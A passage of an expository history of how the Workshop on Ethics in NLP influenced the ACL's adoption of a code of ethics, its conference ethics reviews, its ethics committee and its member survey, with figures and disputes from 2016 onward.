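# How the Workshop on Ethics in NLP influenced ethics review and policy at the Association for Computational Linguistics

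## The workshop and the call for a code of ethics, 2011–2019

The Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing (EthNLP), a one-day research meeting, took place in Valencia, Spain, on 4 April 2017 and again in New Orleans in June 2018. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and its applications include machine translation, speech recognition and chatbots. The field's main scholarly society, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), had no code of ethics when the workshop's organisers began planning in 2016. By 2022 the society had a code, a standing ethics committee, an extra review for papers that raise ethical concerns, and new rules on what authors must disclose. Some of the people who ran the first ethics reviews had organised the workshop or reviewed for it.

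NLP researchers publish mainly at conferences. The ACL holds an annual conference of the same name. Related conferences include NAACL and EACL, which belong to the society's North American and European chapters, and EMNLP, which focuses on empirical methods. Researchers review the submitted papers, area chairs for each subject make recommendations, and the programme chairs decide which papers to accept. A workshop is a smaller event held alongside one of these conferences. Its organisers choose a theme, issue a call for papers and recruit reviewers, known as the programme committee, but they have no say in what the main conference accepts. EthNLP could therefore influence ACL policy only through its ideas and the people who took part.

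### Why university ethics boards miss much NLP research

Universities already had bodies that judge the ethics of research, such as institutional review boards in the United States, which approve or reject studies on human subjects before the work starts. Much NLP research never reaches them. Bender gives three reasons in the 2024 slides *Incorporating ethical considerations directly in to the peer review process*. People affected by a language technology often fall outside the definition of a "human subject". Not all of the research happens at federally funded universities. Even at those universities, researchers often skip the review.

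In *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021) measured how often NLP papers reported ethical review. They searched the ACL Anthology, the society's online archive, for phrases such as "review board" and "consent form", and found that fewer than 0.8% of papers since 2006 had sought a board's approval. The share since 2016 was higher but still under 1.3%. They then read 58 of the papers. Twenty-four had approval for collecting data and 20 for having people annotate it, but only seven for scraping text from the web. One had approval for reusing an existing dataset and one for an entire system. Some researchers may have obtained approval without mentioning it in their papers, though Santy and colleagues thought this highly unlikely.

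### Earlier work: crowdworkers and the French meetings

Some researchers had objected to the field's habits well before 2017, starting with its treatment of the people who label its data. Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where "requesters" post tiny tasks, such as translating a sentence for five cents, and anonymous workers complete them. It could cut the cost of a language dataset to a tenth. Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011) reported in *Amazon Mechanical Turk* that workers earned less than US$2 an hour on average and had no guarantee of payment for work they had done properly. In the surveys they used, 20% of workers named the site as their primary source of income, and these workers carried out more than a third of the tasks, although requesters liked to think of workers as hobbyists.

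Fort and colleagues also estimated the size of the workforce by comparing the number of tasks 1,000 workers said they did in a week with a rough total of 5.95 million tasks. They estimated that between 15,059 and 42,912 workers were active, out of more than 500,000 registered. The figures are much less exact than they look, since the task total is conjectural, but they are evidence against the idea that pay was low because labour was plentiful. Fort and colleagues end the article by asking funding bodies to require review-board approval for crowdsourced experiments.

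Sagot, Fort and colleagues (2011) criticized such platforms in a French paper, *Un turc mécanique pour les ressources linguistiques*. The French NLP society, ATALA, followed with a study day on ethics in Paris in November 2014, and the journal *Traitement Automatique des Langues* published an issue on the subject in 2016. EthNLP was the first ACL workshop on ethics, but LREC, a conference on language resources outside the ACL family, had already hosted a workshop on ethics in collecting and annotating language data in May 2016. Mieskes (2017), in *A Quantitative Study of Data in the NLP community*, cites a survey that Karën Fort and Alain Couillault presented at LREC that year, in which 77% of respondents wanted calls for papers to include ethics among their subjects.

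### Hovy and Spruit's paper

Dirk Hovy, an NLP researcher then at the University of Copenhagen, and Shannon Spruit, an ethicist at Delft University of Technology, brought the subject to the ACL's own annual conference in Berlin in August 2016. In *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (2016), they reported that a search of the ACL Anthology for "ethic*" had produced three results: a panel discussion, a book review, and a paper by Couillault, Fort and two colleagues. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, later told students in the university's *Societal Impact of NLP* slides that Hovy and Spruit's paper had raised awareness "within English-language NLP circles", a qualification that allows for the earlier French discussion.

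Hovy and Spruit attributed the silence to NLP's early reliance on newspapers and novels, whose authors were remote from the research and safe from its results. Social media posts come from living people, and their wording carries traces of the writer's age, gender and social group. Hovy and Spruit set privacy aside, as a problem for all the data sciences, and described several others, named below.

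- *Exclusion* has its source in the data. Every collection of text over-represents some kinds of people, and a model trained on it works less well for the rest. Studies had already found lower accuracy on the language of young people and ethnic minorities. Sometimes it is enough to use fewer examples from the over-represented group.
- *Overgeneralisation* has its source in the model, which produces an answer even on thin evidence. A wrong guess about someone's age may only amuse the recipient of an email, but the same error rate is harder to accept when the guess is about religion or sexual orientation. Hovy and Spruit proposed the test question "would a false answer be worse than no answer?" and suggested confidence thresholds, below which a system gives no answer.
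- *Exposure* depends on what researchers choose to study. If they report again and again that one group's language is hard to process, the group itself may come to seem abnormal (overexposure). Neglect does harm too (underexposure): of the 31 most frequent languages in a sample of Twitter posts from 2013, 11 had no treebank, the grammatically annotated text that developers need for many tools.
- *Dual use* means that one technique can serve good and bad ends. Methods for working out who wrote a historic text can also unmask a political dissident.

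They could offer technical remedies for the first two, but only careful research design for exposure. They thought an individual researcher could hardly solve dual use, and called for a concerted effort by the whole community.

### From Berlin to a workshop and a draft code

After Hovy's presentation, a small group discussed ethics in NLP and whether the ACL should have a code of ethics. The group included Hovy, Margaret Mitchell of Google, Michael Strube of the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies (HITS), and Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. By Daumé's account, an overlapping group later set up the workshop, and Mitchell raised the possibility of a code at the ACL's business meeting. The call for a code therefore predates the workshop, and both grew out of the same conversations.

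Daumé read the codes of other professional bodies, including the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the British Computer Society and the Linguistic Society of America. Unusually, the ACL had no code, and neither did the organisations behind two of the main machine-learning conferences. He then wrote a rough draft that any of the three might use, copying nearly all of it from the existing codes with minor edits.

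Daumé's proposed code had four parts. Towards the public, researchers would make honest claims, communicate the limitations of their results and minimise the negative consequences of computing systems. In their research, they would protect the identities of subjects, respect informed consent, preserve original data and disclose conflicts of interest. The third part, on students and colleagues, covered credit, discrimination and confidentiality. The last part, on compliance, was very short. Members would uphold the code and treat violations as inconsistent with membership, but Daumé did not propose who would hear complaints or how they would be decided. The ACL adopted the ACM's code in March 2020 instead of writing its own.

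### The Valencia workshop

In the call for papers for ACL's *First Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing*, the organisers used Hovy and Spruit's vocabulary almost unchanged. The list of topics includes exclusion, overgeneralisation, exposure and dual use, along with bias and privacy. The organisers wanted papers about actual uses of NLP technology and ruled out general academic ethics, such as conflicts of interest and double-blind reviewing, unless NLP technology could help with it. They did not apply this rule very strictly, since several of the accepted papers are about how researchers review, compete and report.

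The proceedings, ACL's *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (2017), list six organisers: Hovy, Spruit, Mitchell, Strube, Bender and Hanna Wallach, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft. The invited speakers were Graeme Hirst (NLP), Quirine Eijkman (law and security), Jason Baldridge (industry) and Joanna Bryson (artificial intelligence). The organisers chose 13 papers, four as talks, eight as posters and one as a demonstration, and paired the talks with discussants from outside the authors' fields. The subjects ranged from dialect bias in YouTube's automatic captions to the handling of clinical records.

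The programme committee had 157 members, a very large number for 13 papers. They included Daumé and the three researchers who wrote the 2011 article on Mechanical Turk. Agreeing to review for a workshop is a small commitment, so membership is weak evidence of anyone's views on policy. Still, the organisers had brought many established NLP researchers into at least some contact with the subject.

They hoped to "define and raise awareness of ethical considerations in NLP" and to start a recurring theme for later conferences. Their introduction does not mention a code of ethics or ethics review. Strube went further in *The Dark Side of Natural Language Processing* (2017), a press release from his institute, HITS, where he said that computational linguistics should keep to the standards of medical research.

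### Papers that anticipated later rules

The concrete proposals came from individual papers. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, examined the many studies that predict a writer's gender from text. Few defined gender, and many left unclear how they had labelled the writers. Delip Rao and colleagues, for instance, had collected Twitter users by starting from sororities, fraternities and men's and women's hygiene products, and then trained a program to predict the labels. Larson pointed out that this method uses language to assign gender and then to predict it. Larson asked researchers to state what they mean by gender, to leave it out unless the research question needs it, to explain how they assigned the categories, and to respect the difficulties people may have in answering the question. Larson also wrote that what participants say about themselves should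 be the "gold standard". One reviewer objected that researchers who avoid gender might also stop checking their systems for bias. Larson replied that gender is a necessary variable for such checks, and that the other guidelines then apply from the start.

Larson also assigned enforcement to peer reviewers. Because EACL limited long papers to eight pages on submission, Larson suggested that authors could add a few sentences or supply a separate description to be included in the paper after acceptance. Bender records that when NAACL introduced its own ethics review in 2021, the questions for reviewers included whether authors had relied on self-identification, and authors received extra space for ethical considerations.

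Mieskes proposed a similar remedy after checking 1,758 papers from five 2016 conferences by hand. She found 704 whose authors had collected new data or altered existing data. About a third of these used social media posts or other sensitive material, and only about 3.5% of that third reported anonymising it. Mieskes acknowledged that most of the others might have done so without mentioning it, although user names were visible in some papers. Many links to datasets had also stopped working within a short time. Her remedy was an extra page for describing how authors obtained and treated their data, and a checklist for authors and reviewers with simple questions about whether the authors had collected data, how they had processed it, and where readers could find it. The ACL conferences adopted a much longer checklist in 2022.

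In *Ethical by Design* (2017), Jochen Leidner and Vassilis Plachouras of the information company Thomson Reuters adapted a set of privacy principles into a general procedure, with companies in mind. An ethics review board would examine a project when someone proposes it, again when detailed plans exist, and at intervals once the product is in use. The board could ask for changes or veto the work. Leidner and Plachouras tried the idea on two real cases. They thought a board should reject the first, a set of automated accounts that had drowned out a Mexican campaign against violence and corruption on Twitter, at the planning stage. They were less confident that a board would catch the second, an early spell-checker that emailed unfamiliar words from people's documents to its programmer, because a programmer may forget to mention such a feature or not see why it matters.

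Two of their points are relevant to what the ACL did later. First, they wanted codes of ethics to be mandatory. They criticised the 1992 ACM code because compliance was voluntary, violations had no consequences and the wording was too general to settle particular cases. Second, their proposed board would act early, while a project is still easy to stop. Conference reviewers see only finished work, so they can change what is published but are too late to prevent harm to the people studied.

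Shared tasks are competitions in which organisers set a problem, teams submit systems, and the organisers publish a ranking. *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks* (Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues, 2017) raised concerns about how this competition affects research. Teams may keep their best methods vague, tune a system to the scoring formula, or withdraw if they expect to rank poorly. Organisers sometimes enter their own tasks. Parra Escartín and colleagues knew of no actual breach of trust, but they proposed a survey of the community and public checklists on which organisers would declare, for example, whether they or their annotators were taking part. Parra Escartín carried out this proposal with Lynn and other colleagues in *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021), which analysed 175 survey responses and drew up a checklist for organisers.

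### The second workshop and the ethics tracks

The second workshop took place at NAACL in New Orleans on 5 June 2018. Hovy, Mitchell and Strube organised it with the philosopher Mark Alfano. Their call, ACL's *Second Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing*, repeated the first workshop's topics, but fewer authors responded. ACL's *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (2018) contains only two papers; a third talk used the option to present without publishing. One of the papers, by Allen Schmaltz, is about lay summaries and safety disclosures as a means of research oversight. The organisers gave more time to discussion, with science-café-style round tables, and offered students over $5,000 in scholarships.

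The meeting was smaller but had closer ties to the main conference. Amanda Stent, one of the two chairs of that year's NAACL, was an invited speaker. Fourteen people who had written papers for the Valencia workshop, including Larson, Mieskes, Leidner and Parra Escartín, had joined the programme committee.

The organisers' hope for a recurring theme was met when conferences added ethics tracks. A track is a subject area with its own area chairs and knowledgeable reviewers, so an author can submit an ethics paper to the main conference and expect suitable reviewers. NAACL's 2021 review form listed "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness" as a subject area. In the same year, Santy and colleagues mentioned a new track at NLP conferences called "Ethics in NLP", without saying which conference introduced it first or when. These sources show that ethics was a regular subject at NAACL by 2021, but not the year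 it became one there, at ACL or at EMNLP.

Bender presents the track as the outcome of the workshop. Her slides list milestones from the 2011 article through the French meetings and Hovy and Spruit's paper to Valencia, followed by an arrow to "Regular track in ACL conferences". Santy and colleagues credit the discussions at several workshops and tutorials, including the two EthNLP meetings. The order of events fits both accounts. Bender knew the workshop from the inside, so she was well informed but hardly detached. Neither she nor Santy and colleagues point to a decision in which program chairs gave the workshop as their reason.

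## The code of ethics and the first ethics reviews, 2020–2021

An ethics track helped authors who chose to write about ethics but placed no obligation on anyone else. On 5 March 2020 the society's executive committee (the ACL Exec) adopted a code of ethics for all members. Later that year EMNLP became the first conference in the ACL family to set up a committee to review papers on ethical grounds.

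### What the code requires

The ACL adopted the ACM's 2018 code, which had replaced the 1992 version that Leidner and Plachouras criticised. The code opens with seven general principles: contribute to human well-being, avoid harm, be honest, do not discriminate, respect other people's creative work, respect privacy, and honour confidentiality (ACM, 2018). Three other parts cover professional work, leadership and compliance.

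Some of the code's guidance applies directly to everyday NLP research. Under principle 1.6, researchers should collect only the personal information they need and should not reuse it for a new purpose without consent. Under principle 2.8, public access to a system is not enough on its own to imply authorisation, which matters to anyone who copies text from websites in bulk. Principle 2.5 calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess it often or not deploy it. The preamble adds that the code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", so anyone who applies it to a paper still has to weigh its principles against each other.

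The ACL resolution reworded only section 4.2, on violations. ACL members are to encourage everyone in computational linguistics and NLP, rather than all computing professionals, to follow the code. In both versions, a member who recognises a breach should consider reporting it, and the report may lead to "remedial action". The ACM text then refers to an enforcement policy that specifies the action. The ACL removed that reference without replacing it, so the resolution, like Daumé's 2016 draft, had no procedure for hearing a complaint. Neither the resolution nor the ACL announcement signed by the society's president, Hinrich Schütze, gives a reason for the decision or mentions the workshop.

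### The code enters the calls for papers

EMNLP was the first conference to act on the code. EMNLP's *Revised Call for Papers* (2020), with a deadline in May, had no ethics policy. According to ConfIDent's *EMNLP 2020* (2020), an entry in a database of academic conferences, the organisers added one on 10 March, five days after the resolution. The later version, EMNLP's *Call for Papers* (2020), required authors to honour the ACM code and to discuss in the paper any ethical issues their work might raise. The organisers reserved the right to reject a paper if its authors had acted against the code or had "inadequately addressed legitimate ethical concerns".

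In the same year, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, went further: they required all authors to state the potential broader impact of their work, good and bad, and warned that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. In the online discussion *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, one commenter feared that authors without guidance would "think of wildly different things".

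Santy and colleagues credit workshops and tutorials with reforms at NLP conferences, then mention the NeurIPS statements alongside those of NAACL and ACL in 2021. However, NeurIPS is not an ACL conference, and the EthNLP workshops are unlikely to explain its policy. Machine learning researchers were moving in the same direction and may have contributed some of the pressure on the ACL.

### EMNLP 2020: the first ethics review

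The program chairs of EMNLP 2020 recruited an ethics committee only towards the end of the review period. Its chairs were Dirk Hovy, who had co-organised both EthNLP workshops, and Karën Fort, who had reviewed for the first. Of the six other members, Emily Bender had co-organised the first workshop, Margot Mieskes had presented a paper there, and Amanda Stent had spoken at the second. The other three were Ryan Georgi, Alvin Grissom II and Aurélie Névéol.

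In their preface to the proceedings of ACL's 2020 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, the program chairs call the ethics committee a "first". Reviewers and area chairs could flag a paper for the committee over possible misuse, the legality of the data, missing approval for work on human subjects, or suspected plagiarism. The program chairs then considered the committee's assessments alongside the ordinary reviews. They regretted that the schedule had left authors no chance to respond.

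EMNLP reviewers flagged 15 of the 3,359 papers under review. ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a table that ethics chairs fill in for their successors, lists eight as conditional acceptances and six as rejections on ethical grounds. A conditional acceptance takes effect only if the authors make stated changes before the final version is due. The EMNLP figures come from Fort's personal files. For the next conference, the same columns hold the committee's recommendations, not final decisions, and the EMNLP figures may also be recommendations.

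The conference's entry in ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021) mentions "difficult decisions" for the main conference and at least one workshop, and predicts, with regret, that ethics reviews will remain an important part of the process. The conference also held a panel on whether future papers should include ethics statements.

### NAACL 2021: how the review worked

Bender and Fort chaired the next review, for NAACL 2021. They began work in September 2020, about seven months before the review ended. In their report for NAACL (2021), they describe their first aim as pedagogical. They wanted to raise expertise in the field and did not expect to catch every problem.

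They began by publishing guidance for authors a month before the submission deadline. Authors could add an optional "ethical considerations" section, which did not count towards the page limit. The guidance came with questions that the ordinary reviewers were to consider for every paper. Bender reproduces all 17 in her slides, in four groups:

- *New datasets.* Do the authors describe how they respected intellectual property and privacy, how they decided on fair pay for annotators, and whether a review board approved the collection where necessary?
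- *Any dataset, new or old.* Can readers tell which groups of speakers the technology should work for? Do the claims go further than the experiments allow? How did the authors check the quality of the data?
- *Tasks with uses outside linguistics.* How would people use the system? What harm could it do when it works properly, when it gives wrong results, and when someone misuses it? Would the harm fall mainly on people who are already marginalised?
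- *Identity characteristics*, such as gender or race. Did people identify themselves, or did the researchers assign the categories? Why did the researchers choose those categories, and what are the ethical implications of sorting people into them?

Larson had made similar demands about gender in the Valencia paper, which Bender and Fort cite as an example of best practice on identity. They also cite Fort's own 2011 article on Mechanical Turk when they discuss pay for crowdworkers. These citations are the clearest evidence in the first reviews that ideas from the workshop and the people around it had reached the reviewing process.

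The chairs then recruited 38 reviewers, starting with people they knew and asking them for names in regions they had not yet reached. The committee, including the two chairs, represented 22 countries: 15 members worked in Europe, 10 in the United States and Canada, six in Asia, five in Latin America and four in Africa. The chairs wanted to consider papers from several cultural perspectives without leaving the extra work to minorities in the field. The members listed in NAACL's *Ethics Committee* include Hovy, Mieskes, Stent and Leidner, as well as Gilles Adda and Kevin Cohen, Fort's co-authors on the Mechanical Turk article. Nobody reviewed a paper from the country where they worked, an unusual rule meant to protect reviewers from pressure, for instance when they criticised research from powerful institutions at home.

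Ordinary reviewers flagged papers and briefly stated why. The ethics chairs removed the mistaken flags, most of which came with no written reason, and sent each remaining paper to two ethics reviewers. These reviewers looked for concerns, first about the research itself and then about how the authors had described it, and suggested improvements. Each chose one of three recommendations: acceptable as is, conditional acceptance, or rejection on ethical grounds. They reviewed every properly flagged paper, even those with little chance of acceptance, so that all the authors would receive advice.

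The numbers fell at each stage:

1. Reviewers flagged 156 papers: 143 of the 1,797 in the main track, nine of 128 in the industry track and four of 42 system demonstrations.
2. After the chairs' first check, 113 went to ethics reviewers.
3. Only 30 of these were still in contention when the chairs made their recommendations. The rest already stood at "reject" or "maybe reject" in the ordinary review.
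4. For those 30, the chairs recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 conditionally and rejecting four on ethical grounds.

The last step produced only advice. In NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), the program chairs report that they accepted seven papers conditionally, six of which eventually appeared. The seven probably come from the main track alone, since the ethics chairs handled the conditions for industry papers and demonstrations. Some papers also failed on technical grounds. The two reports do not fully explain the difference between 15 and seven, and the final number of papers that NAACL rejected for ethical reasons is unknown.

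Some conditions could be met by adding a few paragraphs. In *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*, Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021) reproduce a letter asking for a fuller discussion of how a technology might fail, whom the failures would harm, whether marginalised groups would experience them more often, and which malicious uses regulators should know about. The ethics chairs acknowledged that an ethical considerations section could not fix every problem, such as a violation of people's privacy during data collection.

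### The program chairs' objection

NAACL's program chairs, Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, thought ethics review was valuable but that a conference was the wrong place for most of it. An institutional review board considers a study before it starts, has members from several disciplines, and can spend months discussing changes with the researchers. A conference committee has only a few weeks and sees the paper after the work is finished. At NAACL, the ethics reviewers sometimes objected to the treatment of data or the pay of annotators in studies that a board had approved, and the authors had little opportunity to explain. Disputes over websites' terms of service were also hard to settle, because the committee and the authors would cite different clauses. The program chairs wanted to leave the review of human subjects research to the boards and terms of service to universities' legal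 departments. For researchers without access to either, they suggested a standing ACL review board.

As Hakkani-Tur and colleagues summarise the disagreement, Bender and Fort replied that a board decides whether researchers should carry out a study, while a conference decides whether to publish it. The program chairs thought these two questions were essentially the same.

The program chairs were right about timing, and Bender and Fort also urged researchers to consider ethics at the outset. But the chairs' remedy depends on boards that see little of the field's work. In a fictional case from the ACM booklet, a board approves a medical study that links three anonymised datasets, and a researcher then wants to publish the linking software. The board may also lack the expertise to see that publishing it could expose the people in the data, and the researchers remain responsible for the risk.

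### ACL-IJCNLP 2021: more papers and a faster process

Xanda Schofield, Min-Yen Kan and Malvina Nissim chaired the third review, which was for the society's 2021 annual conference, held jointly with IJCNLP, a conference of the Asian federation for the field. Their documented links are to people around the workshop. Schofield had taught the 2020 tutorial *Integrating Ethics in the NLP curriculum* with Bender and Hovy, and Kan and Nissim had served on Bender and Fort's NAACL committee. The chairs took most of their questions from NAACL but tightened a few. NAACL had asked whether any harms were likely to fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, while ACL's *Ethics Review Questions* required reviewers to check that the authors had ensured that this would not happen.

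Reviewers referred about 247 papers. According to the chairs' entry in ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021), a small committee set aside 50 that had arrived by mistake, and authors withdrew another 13. About 115 had common problems that did not need detailed study, such as missing information about pay or privacy. These papers received one ethics reviewer, while papers with more complex issues always received two. The chairs wrote standard passages for the recurring issues and reviewed papers that were very likely to fail on technical grounds themselves.

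The committee made decisions only on papers that were on course for acceptance. It asked for changes to 28 and rejected none. But the chairs noted that they would have rejected several papers that the technical reviewers had already turned down, and the ACL table lists two recommendations for rejection that the technical decisions made moot.

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed for ethics | Conditional acceptance | Rejection on ethical grounds |
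|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL-IJCNLP 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |

EMNLP had published no ethics guidance, and its reviewers probably flagged only the papers that troubled them most. Reviewers at the later conferences had a list of questions and also flagged ordinary omissions, which authors could usually fix. The last column is therefore not evidence that papers became more ethical within a year.

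One of the chairs' main complaints was that they had too little time. The conference had set its schedule without them, and in April 2021 they had three days between receiving the list of tentative acceptances and returning their decisions. Another was Softconf, the conference software, which had no separate form for ethics reviews and sometimes hid papers' details after a technical deadline. The committee tracked its work in spreadsheets instead, and these did not always match the system.

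The third was scope. The program chairs were unsure whether the committee should handle papers submitted to two places at once, or check that authors had the right to redistribute their data. The organisers had warned in ACL's *Ethics FAQ* that papers could fail on "ethical or legal concerns", but the ethics chairs did not think their reviewers had the expertise to judge copyright. They proposed that authors tick a box to confirm they had legal permission, and that authors protect the ACL from any claims.

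In one case, an area chair had rejected a paper for ethical reasons during the ordinary review, and the program chairs asked for the committee's opinion. The committee deferred to the area chair because it did not want to become the only body that could reject a paper on ethical grounds. Schofield, Kan and Nissim compared an ethical flaw to an error in a mathematical proof, which at least one reviewer must be able to recognise but any reviewer may count against the paper. They also recommended term limits for ethics reviewers so that the work would not stay with "a fixed coterie", a reasonable concern given how many names recurred from one committee to the next.

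### Should conferences judge ethics at all?

A paper had already raised this question before the first ethics review. At EMNLP 2019, Huajie Chen and colleagues presented a system that predicts prison terms. According to Bender's slides, the program receives a prosecutor's accusation and the list of charges, and predicts a sentence in months for each charge. The researchers trained it on published records of China's Supreme People's Court. They intended it to give officials who review judgments an independent check, not to replace the judge.

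The next year, Leins, Lau and Baldwin asked in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* whether EMNLP should have published the paper, who should have decided, and on what basis. They were concerned that if a court later voided a case, its record might stay in the dataset and continue to influence predictions. They also suggested that decisions about human freedom may need more consideration than an algorithm can give, and that such systems arguably should not be used at all.

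The legal scholar Dimitrios Tsarapatsanis and the computer scientist Nikolaos Aletras answered with a defence of academic freedom, *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*. It appeared in the Findings of ACL-IJCNLP 2021, a separate publication for papers beyond those accepted to the main conference. According to Bender's summary, their argument has three parts. First, academic freedom is itself a value, which reviewers must balance against others, such as the privacy of people in the data. Second, NLP researchers come from countries with different laws and moral traditions, so the community should default to the most permissive position where these conflict. Third, they warned of "moralism", the belief that research should have ethical goals beyond the disinterested pursuit of knowledge.

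Bender rejects the charge of censorship. Conferences already judge papers on quality and reject many, and she thinks they are equally entitled to judge whether a paper is ethically suitable. She adds that academic freedom brings a responsibility for academic integrity, and that good ethical practice and scientific validity are "almost never at odds".

That last claim fits many of the problems that the first committees found. A paper that does not describe its annotators or the speakers in its data is also worse science. The claim fits the prison-term paper less well, because people could still object to a perfectly accurate system on the grounds that no algorithm should help decide how long someone spends in prison. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras have a stronger point about whose values should decide such a case, although their default would hold everyone to the standards of the least demanding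 tradition. NAACL's international committee and the ACM's written code partly addressed this concern, but reviewers still had to decide how the code applied.

In a 2020 dispute in Germany, critics had to rely on public protest. The organisers of a shared task at GermEval, a series of competitions on German-language processing, invited teams to work on the "Prediction of Intellectual Ability and Personality Traits from Text". According to the University of Hamburg's page *GermEval 2020 Shared Task*, the data paired people's answers to psychological tests with their IQ scores and school grades. Researchers objected on a mailing list and on Twitter. In a public statement on the university's website, the organisers agreed that IQ tests were "a questionable instrument" and that their technical description had not reflected the ethical issues. They also wrote a paper on the controversy, *Ethical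 considerations of the GermEval20 Task 1* (Johannßen, Biemann and Scheffer, 2020), subtitled with the question of whether such work was forbidden research or a gain of knowledge. They changed the task's title to refer to "cognitive and motivational style", and the conference added a panel discussion, but the task went ahead.

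## The ethics committee and ethics review in ACL Rolling Review, 2021–2026

The committees that ran the first three ethics reviews each wrote a procedure for a single conference. The ACL Exec had discussed this problem on 11 November 2020, when only EMNLP had held a review. According to ACL's *2020Q4 Exec Meeting Minutes* (2020), members noted that the conferences had no instructions for applying the code of ethics consistently, and wanted a uniform standard. Hinrich Schütze thought a paper should fail if its authors had broken a data agreement with a company such as Twitter. Rada Mihalcea, the next president, asked who would decide whether they had. Another member proposed an ethics officer on the Exec.

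### A standing committee

Early in 2021 the Exec decided to form an ethics committee and asked Mihalcea and Timothy Baldwin, one of the critics of the prison-term paper, to coordinate it. ACL's *2021Q1 Minutes (public version)* (2021) lists the questions the Exec left for the committee: how members should report an ethics case, what would happen afterwards, and how the new body would differ from the Professional Conduct Committee, which deals with members' behaviour towards one another.

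The Exec approved the committee's founding statement on 15 April 2021 and its members on 29 September, and the committee dates its establishment to 6 October. In the statement, ACL asked the committee to write guidelines, keep the conferences' ethics chairs consistent with one another, explain how members can report concerns, and publish educational material. The committee was to advise on what counts as ethical research "as opposed to e.g., making value judgments", but this distinction is hard to maintain because any such advice rests on values.

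In *ACL Establishes Its Ethics Committee*, Mihalcea announced three co-chairs with five-year terms (Karën Fort, Min-Yen Kan and Yulia Tsvetkov) and six members with three-year terms (Luciana Benotti, Mark Dredze, Pascale Fung, Dirk Hovy, Jin-Dong Kim and Malvina Nissim), drawn from the society's three world regions. At least three of the nine had taken part in the Valencia workshop. Hovy had co-organised it, Fort had reviewed for it, and Dredze had co-written a paper there on research protocols for studying health through social media. Four of the nine had already run ethics reviews, including Kan and Nissim, who had chaired the ACL-IJCNLP review. This experience probably counted for more than a connection with the workshop.

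### Advice without enforcement

The Exec had set no detailed limits on the committee's work, so the members chose their own. In the ACL Ethics Committee's *2022Q1 Reports* (2022), the co-chairs wrote that the committee would focus on long-term policy and advise organisers who asked, but would not run ethics reviews, keep a pool of reviewers or handle individual cases. These limits made the workload manageable for nine volunteers, but did not answer the Exec's question about what should happen when someone reports a violation.

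The committee compared the practices of EACL, NAACL and ACL-IJCNLP in 2021 and drafted separate guidelines for authors, reviewers and organisers. The guidelines were all suggestions, and the committee marked which practices were common and which were controversial. It gave authors no checklist, because authors who ticked every box might still miss an ethical problem in their work.

Revising the three sets of guidelines took years, and the co-chairs were still compiling them in the ACL Ethics Committee's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). The co-chairs had acknowledged in the committee's *2023Q1 Reports* (2023) that most conferences had turned to the guidelines of ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the shared reviewing system. The committee has no authority over ARR, but it influenced ARR by commenting on drafts and through shared members. Fung was an ARR co-chair, and Hovy was ARR's ethics review chair. Amanda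 Stent, an invited speaker at the second EthNLP workshop, wrote the first draft of ARR's guidelines for ethics reviewers.

A dispute after EMNLP 2023 showed the drawback of the ethics committee's purely advisory role. Some authors had put statements that had not been peer-reviewed into the ethical considerations sections of their final versions, which some committee members and outsiders considered misuse. The ACL Ethics Committee's *2024Q1 Reports* (2024) describe long deliberations but no official action. The Exec then created a separate Publication Ethics Committee to handle such cases.

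The Publication Ethics Committee handles misconduct in publishing, such as plagiarism and the use of language models to write reviews, and complaints about published papers. The ACL policy names Aoife Cahill, Leon Derczynski and Kokil Jaidka as the committee's co-chairs since 2024. Ethics reviewers mainly consider whether research could harm people. Their work overlaps with the committee's because ARR also allows them to raise concerns about plagiarism and falsified results.

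### The survey of members

The ACL Ethics Committee's first large project was a survey of ACL members. It opened in mid-January 2022 and ran for about five weeks. Its eight questions combined multiple choice with space for comments. The committee asked whether a conference should be able to reject a paper solely on ethical grounds, whether researchers should avoid some applications altogether, and who is accountable when someone misuses a language technology. It also asked which tasks it should treat as most urgent.

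The committee said in its *Call for Participation in the 2022 ACL Ethics Survey* (2022) that it hoped to publish the results by the end of February. It presented them at the ACL conference in Toronto on 11 July 2023, after members had classified the written answers by hand. *Understanding Ethics in NLP Authoring and Reviewing* (Benotti, Fort and colleagues, 2023) reports that, when asked about urgent tasks, half of the respondents wanted more resources and discussion to raise awareness and clarify review policies, 36% wanted training materials for authors and reviewers, and 26% wanted more outreach. The figures add up to more than 100% because the categories overlap.

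The draft report, which Benotti and colleagues archived with their teaching materials, is titled *Yes, We Care (more)!*, echoing the title of Fort and Couillault's 2016 survey paper. The committee claimed a mandate for more ethics training when it announced the presentation in ACL's *Plenary* (2023). The survey is weaker evidence than that claim implies, since people who care about ethics are the most likely to answer questions about it. The committee knew about this problem, because in 2023 it warned the organisers of another ACL survey, on preprints, that volunteers might not represent the membership.

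About 20 people attended the training that followed, which Benotti, Fort, Kan and Tsvetkov taught at EACL in May 2023. They had proposed a half-day tutorial for 100 people, preferably at the ACL conference. Participants worked in groups on abstracts with ethical flaws. The presenters based the abstracts on real studies to make the mistakes realistic, but invented them to avoid embarrassing anyone.

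### New members and later work

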